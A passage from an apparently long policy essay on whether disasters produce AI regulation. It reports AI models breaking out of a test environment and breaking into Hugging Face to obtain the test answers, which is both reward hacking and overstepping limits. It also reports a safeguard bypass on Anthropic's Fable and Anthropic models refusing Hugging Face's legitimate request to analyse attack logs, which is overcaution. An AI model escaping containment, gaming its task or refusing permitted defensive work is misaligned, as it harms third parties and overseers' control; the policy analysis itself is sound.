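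The federal response has been much weaker. Congress held hearings and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, began an investigation. But in late October 2026, the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". Eight states had sued OpenAI that month under general consumer-protection laws, so they did not need to wait for new ones.

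Legislators acted on the deaths linked to chatbots before any court had decided what caused them. Suicide usually has several causes, so the companies could dispute the link, but families could quote the saved conversations. That evidence was enough for legislators, though it might not have been enough for a jury.

### Sexual images made with AI

Congress did act on fake sexual images with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The first conviction came in April 2026, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty to using AI to make and distribute such images. The FTC began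 enforcing the removal rule that May and launched a website for complaints, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

The act is weak evidence that Congress will overrule the AI industry. The Senate passed it unanimously, and its supporters included technology leaders, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The act also regulates people who publish the images and platforms that host them, so a company can comply without changing the AI model that makes them.

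The next scandal came around the beginning of 2026, when users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of such images, some of them of minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X. X announced new limits on the image tool, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

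The Grok scandal had its clearest effect in the EU. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on "nudification" tools. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amended law is dated 8 July, about six months after the scandal, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The scandal is the most likely reason for the timing, because undressing apps had existed for years without prompting an EU ban. It did not lead to the Take It Down Act, which was already law, or start the British effort to outlaw nudification tools, which the government had announced in December 2025.

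The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general tools such as Grok if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce these images and lack reasonable safeguards. As Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, earlier EU law mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms.

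The ban is fairly narrow. It excludes realistic pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it might not cover a notorious Grok image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The preamble also says the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. They can train the same model as before if they add adequate safeguards before releasing it.

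The EU adopted this ban in a law that mostly relaxed its AI rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the bill through Parliament, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Some of those duties would otherwise have begun in August 2026, so legislators had to finish the bill before then, and the ban could pass quickly with it.

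Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they needed, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Those appointments were more than a year late, though one day is too short to judge the ban itself.

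### What this predicts about misaligned AI

These cases support premise 2 of the countercase, that highly visible harm can lead to strict rules despite an industry's opposition. California and New York both overrode objections from technology companies or their trade groups. But this section includes only harms that led to rules, so it cannot show how often AI harms do so.

These cases also had features that a disaster caused by misaligned AI might lack. Each had victims the public could identify and an obvious product to blame. Officials could recognise the harm without understanding how the AI worked, because the problem was a car's movement, a message or a picture. An inspector can check whether an image tool breaks the EU ban by asking it for a forbidden image, but that kind of test would miss a misaligned model that behaved well until the inspection was over.

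The remedies also required little sacrifice from governments. A country can ban undressing apps without falling behind China in AI, and a developer can restrict what its chatbot tells children while continuing to train more capable models. Trump could sign the Take It Down Act and still warn states not to regulate AI, because the act placed little burden on the leading AI companies.

If a misaligned AI system harmed identifiable people and the records made its role clear, governments would probably restrict that product or use. They might do so within weeks where a permit system existed, and within about two years where they needed a new law. On this evidence, they would be much less likely to stop the developer from training or releasing its next frontier model. None of these governments tried to, and only the Cruise suspension kept a whole AI system out of use until its developer could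 show it had fixed the problem. The break-ins by autonomous AI agents in 2026 are a closer test, because they involved frontier models acting outside the limits their developers had set.

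## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the political response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which take actions on computers instead of only answering questions. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems, and others proposed more bills over the following months. None of these bills had become law by the start of December.

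### How the break-in became known

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and that the test environment gave them no direct internet access. But the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

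The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also accessed accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Neither company reported any injury.

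| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system broke in, without knowing whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses the accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research firms publish technical reports |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models were active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), other AI executives called for more information, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The technical reports appeared 46 days after the attack. Forlini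 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

Ten days is fast for attributing an attack, but the speed depended on OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI held the records of what its models had been doing. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know whose models attacked it.

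The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and suggested worse harm to come, and lawmakers and the public learned of OpenAI's part on the same day. News organisations abroad covered the admission at once. For example, the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which combined reports from three international agencies.

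People disagreed about what the break-in showed. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the model was "just trying to finish its homework" and that this should frighten people more than malice would (Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*). A security expert quoted by Tom's Hardware called it a failure of control, because the test environment had not contained the models. All three have a point. OpenAI did not intend its models to steal the answers from another company, so this was misalignment in at least a loose sense. But OpenAI had told them to attack software and had removed safeguards that might have stopped them. Either side could use the event to argue its case, as after Three Mile Island.

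By mid-August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had accessed outside systems and exploited weaknesses during tests, according to Lieu. This made it harder to blame the incidents on one careless developer.

### The order that took two models offline in June

A month before the break-in, the US government forced two frontier models off the market without waiting for a disaster. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company disabled both models for everyone that evening.

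The government acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Users could reportedly get Fable to perform like Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The department first let Anthropic supply Mythos to approved organisations, then lifted the controls on 30 June. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

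Deployment pessimists have to explain this order. The government halted two commercially valuable products on a suspicion, even though it was hostile to AI regulation and competing with China. There was no licensing system for AI models, but officials found a power that let them demand a licence.

The order is weaker evidence about misaligned AI because it concerned what foreigners might do with the models. The July break-in began with American staff testing a model inside an American company, which an export licence would not stop. The government also dropped the controls after 18 days. Lieu argued that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument", and that it had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world.

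### Bills that were ready before the news

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would apply only to AI companies that earn at least $500 million a year. It would require them to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

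The sponsors cited the break-in, but they had not written the bill in response to OpenAI's admission. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had likewise published a draft in June that grew into the FRONTIER Act. Kingdon's account would predict this order of events.

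The dates also weaken a common criticism of the bill. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Reason's other objections do not depend on timing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, doubted that the government could use a shutdown power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

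Hugging Face's defence shows another drawback of strict controls. Tom's Hardware reports that the company first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the records of the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model that anyone can download. An American shutdown order would not reach copies of such a model abroad.

More proposals followed in the Senate and the House. The main ones would give the work to several different parts of the government:

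| Proposal | What it would do | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut down the largest systems | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Require public safety plans, audits and incident reports | Commerce Department |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set standards for using AI agents securely | A standards institute within the Commerce Department |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents | Federal Trade Commission |
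| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department |

When thalidomide and Three Mile Island led to new rules, a regulator already existed in each case to enforce them. Congress had not agreed on who would enforce rules for frontier AI.

Some of these bills would also do less than their names suggest. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on 3 September, would give the standards institute a year to write standards. These would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would press federal contractors to meet them. Sabin (2026) wrote in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that Washington had been slow to respond and that other AI bills had not gained much traction.

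### Whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the break-in that its sponsors used to promote it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: the break-in began during a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it matters that OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and under the draft it must take place in a controlled environment. Officials could therefore argue that the exception ended when the models escaped. OpenAI could answer that the models were still taking part in "other structured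 testing", which the draft does not define.

The second problem depends on two words. The bill applies to a company that operates a system costing over $100 million in computing to develop, offers "such technology" to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Suppose "such technology" means one particular model:

- A prototype that the company never sells would never qualify.
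- A model released in 2026 could not qualify until 2027 at the earliest, because it earned nothing in 2025.

On that reading, the bill would not cover the newest models, which are the ones people worry about most. If "such technology" means a company's large AI systems in general, OpenAI would very probably qualify, and the bill could cover its prototypes too. The draft requires the Secretary to update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers, so officials could resolve this doubt. It does not let them change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exception for testing.

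Even if the bill had applied, it would have been slow to help. It would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but OpenAI's models were active for several days in total, and Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack might have been over before the first report was due. A shutdown order would be more useful against a danger that continued or seemed likely to recur.

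Lieu says the power is for dealing with a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Under the draft, the Secretary can use it only after determining that an incident "has occurred", but the incident need not be catastrophic. It can be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or an AI system resisting a lawful shutdown without hurting anyone. The Secretary could therefore act on some warning shots, but could not keep a model off the market just because nobody had been able to verify that it was safe.

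The draft would also exempt nonpublic information in companies' reports from freedom-of-information laws. The Secretary would have to report to Congress only after ordering a company to act. Confidentiality might encourage companies to be frank, but officials could know about a serious incident long before the public did, which would make it less likely to become a focusing event.

### Six days in September

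The Senate came closest to agreement in the second week of September. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

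Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none had enough support. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it, and his deputy did not expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

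The two most powerful opponents had heard the warnings and rejected them. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, and the June order gives that claim some support. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China.

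This counts against premise 1 of the countercase, about inaction before a disaster, because the president and the Speaker were paying attention and chose not to regulate, for reasons the break-in did not remove. An event that kills people may still change their views, but more publicity for an event like the July break-in probably would not.

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Josh Hawley of Missouri thought the administration was already testing some AI models informally and wanted a law to formalize the testing.

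### The new majority and the old Congress

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so it cannot show how many voters were thinking about agents that break out of tests.

A majority of this size can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, hopes to persuade Trump instead. He told NPR that the president "changes his mind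 every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). President Kennedy changed his mind about the 1962 drug bill within weeks, but unlike Trump, he had never called the danger a hoax.

Democrats also disagreed about how to organise Congress's work on AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado senator, proposed a special committee and complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything" since a Senate working group began three years earlier, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel to protect their powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint House-Senate committee. On 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the joint committee.

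Winning the election made some Democrats more ambitious, which could lose them Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have blocked states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws and let states keep stricter ones. It would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not accepted the changes, and Lieu was drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. By late November, reformers were at real risk of failing to unite behind one proposal.

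Lieu still wanted the Kill Switch Act passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. He had some reason for optimism, since House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-ranking post and polling he cites found that 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. But on 26 November, four months after he introduced the bill, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

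### Faster action on chips and electricity

Congress moved faster on other AI subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators had introduced the bill in September, after the break-in.

Chip exports are an even sharper comparison. On 29 October the New York Times reported that, according to American intelligence officials, a former executive at Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed on a list of companies subject to export restrictions.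 The leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues describe.

Commerce may have been preparing the rule before the scandal, so the 18-day gap does not prove that the scandal caused it. The department already had the powers it needed, and the rule targeted China. Johnson wanted to leave AI developers alone because of the rivalry with China, but in the chip dispute that rivalry was a reason to regulate. The two cases suggest that American politicians will accept strict AI rules after a scandal if the rules appear to help the United States stay ahead.

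None of these measures tested or restrained an AI agent. A law about electricity bills would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment, and chip controls are mainly a way to slow Chinese developers.

### Restraint by the developer

OpenAI restricted its own work before any government required it to. It shut down its model-testing systems to assess the damage, according to Tom's Hardware, and announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype and limited researchers' access to it.

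These steps probably reduced the immediate danger more than any bill did, since a company can change its own systems within hours. But they applied mainly to research, and OpenAI had never planned to sell the prototype it gave up. It also decided for itself what to restrict and when to stop. Outside researchers reviewed the models' behaviour during the incident, but OpenAI had invited them.

Voluntary restraint can also weaken the case for a law, as BP's compensation fund did after Deepwater Horizon. Johnson made a similar argument in September when he said that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to.

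### States and other countries

State governments were concerned with other dangers that autumn, such as chatbots' potential harm to children. Lau and colleagues expect the states to move faster than Congress in 2027, because Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. Many of the winning candidates had promised to address data centres and digital surveillance, but laws on those subjects would again not deal with rogue agents.

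The European Union had finished its main AI legislation of the year by 8 July, three days before the attack, so the break-in could not have influenced it. At a meeting of the G20 group of large economies around the start of September, US officials urged other members to take a hands-off approach to AI, Sabin reports. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the two superpowers and most other governments with nuclear plants were negotiating a treaty within three months.

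### An open window or an alarm without a law

The American response to the break-in was much stronger at the start of the legislative process than at the end:

| Measure | Result by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | International coverage, and replies from the president and the Speaker | High |
| Agenda | Senate negotiations, a new House caucus and plans for 2027 | High |
| Proposals | Two major bills drafted before the news, but no agreement on which to pass | Moderate |
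| Binding rules | No federal law on the safety of AI agents | None |
| Restraint of deployment | Voluntary limits on research, with no lasting government halt | Low |

On one reading of this record, the policy window is still open. Congress had only a few working weeks between the admission and the elections. The party that wants stricter rules was about to take control of both houses, and its members planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV. A group of business leaders was calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Less than five months is also a short time for Congress, which took almost 17 months to respond to the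 Exxon Valdez spill.

The less hopeful reading is that the alarm faded without producing a law. The proposals were ready in July and had sponsors from both parties, but they stalled, much like the bipartisan rail-safety bill after East Palestine. Since then, the FRONTIER Act has moved away from its Republican sponsor, and attention has shifted to electricity and chips. The main obstacle is the president, who has already considered the danger and dismissed it, and who can veto bills until January 2029.

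The second reading better describes what had happened by December. The first depends on Trump signing the kind of bill he has opposed, or on dozens of Republicans voting to override his veto. That could happen, especially if another break-in does serious damage, but the law would then be due in large part to the new break-in.

The break-in is still only a partial test of the countercase, because nobody died, the attack ended within days, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. It is better evidence about how governments respond to warning shots. A leading AI company admitted that its models had escaped and attacked another company, which is close to the wake-up call that many people worried about misaligned AI had imagined. The break-in led to bills, but nearly five months later Congress had not made it illegal to run the same test again in the same way.

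## What separates disasters that changed the law from those that did not

A list of famous disasters exaggerates how often disasters change the law, because people are more likely to remember the ones that did. This is selection bias, which arises when the choice of cases depends on the outcome being explained. If 10 of 100 serious accidents lead to a strict law, and people remember 90% of those 10 but only 10% of the other 90, they will remember nine of each kind. They will then think that half of all serious accidents change the law, when only one in ten does.

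Adding a few well-known failures, such as Deepwater Horizon, does not solve the problem, because they were also chosen partly for their outcomes. It is better to count every event of a certain kind, whatever happened afterwards. Researchers have done this for natural hazards, mass shootings and corporate scandals, with three different results.

### Studies that count every event

In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework, a UN-coordinated plan for reducing losses from natural hazards. Countries graded their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 to 5. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used these grades to test whether disasters had improved policy in 85 countries. The study measured how much each country's average grade changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. It compared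 this change with the number and severity of the hazards that struck the country in 2007–2011, relative to its long-term average. The hazard data covered 10,976 events since 1970.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe hazards did not progress more than the rest. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered economic losses several times higher than usual, but Chile's average grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the study, while Japan's did not change.

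Japan's result also shows a limit of the study. The country's losses included the 2011 tsunami, which led to tough new standards for its reactors, but the grades measured preparation for natural hazards in general and could easily miss a strict rule for one industry. Officials also graded their own governments, and some may have given lower grades because a disaster made them realise how badly prepared they were.

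*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that disasters had a limited effect on what local governments did. It compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Larger economic losses led to more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with fairly capable governments. The number of deaths had little effect. Cities that had suffered more disasters took fewer measures against other types of hazard, which suggests that governments may prepare for the type of disaster they last suffered rather than for other types.

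Mass shootings have a clearer effect on legislators, though often not the one that supporters of gun control want. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws in the American states from 1990 to 2014. It compares changes in gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in other states. In a simplified example, if gun bills rose from 16 to 20 in a state with a shooting and from 16 to 18 in other states, two of the four extra bills would be attributed to the shooting.

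A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. But the number of laws that tightened gun control did not rise significantly, and in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened it more than doubled. After a school shooting in Florida, for instance, legislators allowed teachers to carry guns. Shootings that killed at least ten people, however, seem to have led both parties to pass more laws that tightened gun control. This result is tentative because it comes from only 11 combinations of state and year.

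This method misses any response that all the states share. In 2012 gunmen attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama failed to get new restrictions through Congress, but 16 states and the District of Columbia passed gun-control laws the next year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Neither shooting happened in most of those states, so Luca and colleagues would count much of their response as a national trend. They could also classify only 37% of the laws as tightening or loosening gun control, mostly because the people who classified them often disagreed. The finding that shootings do not tighten gun control is therefore less certain than the finding that Republican legislatures loosen it.

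Of the three, corporate scandals best support the countercase. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, collected 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and tested whether past scandals help predict new regulations, controlling for past regulations. Scandals did help across the countries as a whole, and the effect was significant in 14 of the 26 taken individually. It was absent before 1946 and disappeared after the early 1970s, perhaps because scandals and regulations had both become so common that they were hard to match.

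Such a test shows whether the scandals or the rules came first, but it cannot prove that the scandals caused the rules. The study also took its scandals from leading newspapers, so it measures what happens after wrongdoing that has already attracted attention. An AI accident that never made the news might have no effect on regulation.

These results support a weaker version of premise 2 of the countercase. Disasters have repeatedly led to strict rules, but nothing here suggests that they usually do. Like a corporate scandal and unlike a flood, an AI disaster would have a company to blame. However, if AI safety became as partisan as gun control, each party might respond to a disaster by passing more of the laws it already wanted.

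Scandals cannot change much when opinions are fixed, according to a review in Prospect of a book by the political scientists Culpepper and Lee. In 2023 the two surveyed 36,000 people in four countries about climate change. Americans held similar views to the others but were unusually certain that they understood the issue. The review also cites cryptocurrency, where the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, could have led to reform in 2022, but polarisation and disinformation weakened its effect. American opinion on AI safety did not yet look as fixed in late 2026, since the main bills had sponsors from both parties.

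### Comparing the cases

The statistical studies say little about why one disaster leads to a law and another does not. Individual cases are better for that, as long as nobody treats them as a random sample. The table below compares ten national or state responses on eight conditions that might matter:

- **Clear cause:** officials could establish what had happened and who was responsible.
- **Known victims:** the public could identify people who had been harmed in that country.
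- **Draft ready:** a workable proposal existed before the event or within weeks of it.
- **Regulator:** an agency already had legal power over the activity.
- **Advocates:** organised groups pressed for stricter rules.
- **Industry split:** part of the industry supported them.
- **Executive support:** the president, chancellor, governor or responsible agency wanted to act.
- **Low cost:** restraint seemed cheap at the time.

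| Case | Clear cause | Known victims | Draft ready | Regulator | Advocates | Industry split | Executive support | Low cost | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Statute |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Agency rules |
| Colgan Air crash | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Statute |
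| Fukushima, Germany | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Statute |
| Exxon Valdez | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Statute |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Agency rules |
| East Palestine | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Agency rules |
| Cruise robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Permits suspended |
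| Chatbots, California | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Statute |
| AI agent break-in, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | None by December |

These ratings are rough, and several are debatable, but executive support stands out because it was present in all nine cases that produced a binding measure and absent after the AI agent break-in. The disasters may have partly caused that support, however. President Kennedy supported the drug bill only after the thalidomide story broke, and Merkel had extended the lives of Germany's reactors a few months before she closed some of them.

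Existing regulators also mattered. They could act after Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine even though Congress did not pass the safety bills. California's chatbot law is the exception, since the state passed it without having a chatbot regulator.

The burden of restraining an industry comes closest to separating the disasters that led to new statutes from those with weaker results. None of the five statutes seemed very burdensome to the politicians who passed it. Restraint was a heavy burden after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, and agencies acted without a major new safety statute. However, hindsight can distort this comparison, because a rule may seem light only because a legislature accepted it. The 1962 drug law, for example, seemed to impose little burden until Peltzman estimated the losses to patients.

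Nearly all the cases had a clear cause, so this does not distinguish the successes from the failures. A clear cause may still be essential, because an event is unlikely to become a famous case if nobody can work out what caused the harm. A ready draft was also common among the successes, but it was not enough after East Palestine or the 2026 break-in.

New rules have passed even when the industry mostly opposed them, as drug companies, oil companies and technology trade groups did. But divisions within an industry can help. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a consumer protection agency for financial products. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the University of Sheffield's SPERI institute, argues that divisions within the financial industry made its opposition to the agency ineffective. AI companies already disagree about regulation, so they would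 not necessarily unite against new rules after a disaster.

East Palestine is the clearest exception to the pattern, because the bill failed despite being fully drafted, with sponsors from both parties and the support of two presidents. A supporter of the countercase could call this bad luck with the legislative calendar. Germany is an exception in the opposite direction, because it gave up a major source of electricity after an accident that harmed nobody in Germany.

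The first 737 MAX crash met several of the conditions and the FAA still let the aircraft fly, which is another reason not to assume that the conditions guarantee government action.

Ten cases are also too few to show which conditions matter most. Even if each of the eight conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. The conditions also depend on one another. For example, organised advocates can produce a draft and win over a president.

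The table suggests that a deadlier AI disaster would leave victims and might change a president's mind, but that it would not quickly create an experienced regulator, and that restraining AI would still mean giving up a lot.

### When governments agree with one another

International agreements are even harder to reach because no higher authority can overrule a government that refuses. The newsletter study that credited the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl treaties suggests five conditions for agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready-made solution.

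Three of these closely match conditions in the table. The clear cause and the ready solution are the same, and the institution resembles a regulator. Cross-border harm replaces the known victims, because a government has less reason to negotiate over a danger that stays abroad. Aligned interests cover both executive support and the cost of restraint.

The ozone agreement shows how a visible danger, diplomatic preparation and available substitutes can work together. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the danger vivid. By then a UN environmental body had done preparatory work for a treaty, and DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out 98% of the chemicals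 it covers, relative to 1990 levels. The substitutes split the industry and made it cheap to give up the old chemicals, but nobody has an equivalent substitute for frontier AI.

The study compares only four main cases (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19), which is too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The condition "aligned political interests" is also nearly circular, since governments that sign a treaty must have thought it was in their interests. The study presents the conditions as a rough guide and does not claim that they predict what governments will do.

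Still, COVID-19 gives some reason to take these four conditions seriously. The pandemic's harm crossed borders and an institution for handling it already existed, but there was no agreed cause and governments' interests were not aligned. An AI disaster could easily lack the same two conditions, because rival governments might blame each other's models and have no institution they both trusted to investigate.

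### The case against crisis laws

Critics argue that alarm is a bad guide to policy, even when a disaster leads to a law. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that social pressure can magnify the resulting errors until a whole society fears the wrong thing.

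"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" describes two processes that feed each other. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people express a belief to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. A striking event usually sets off both.

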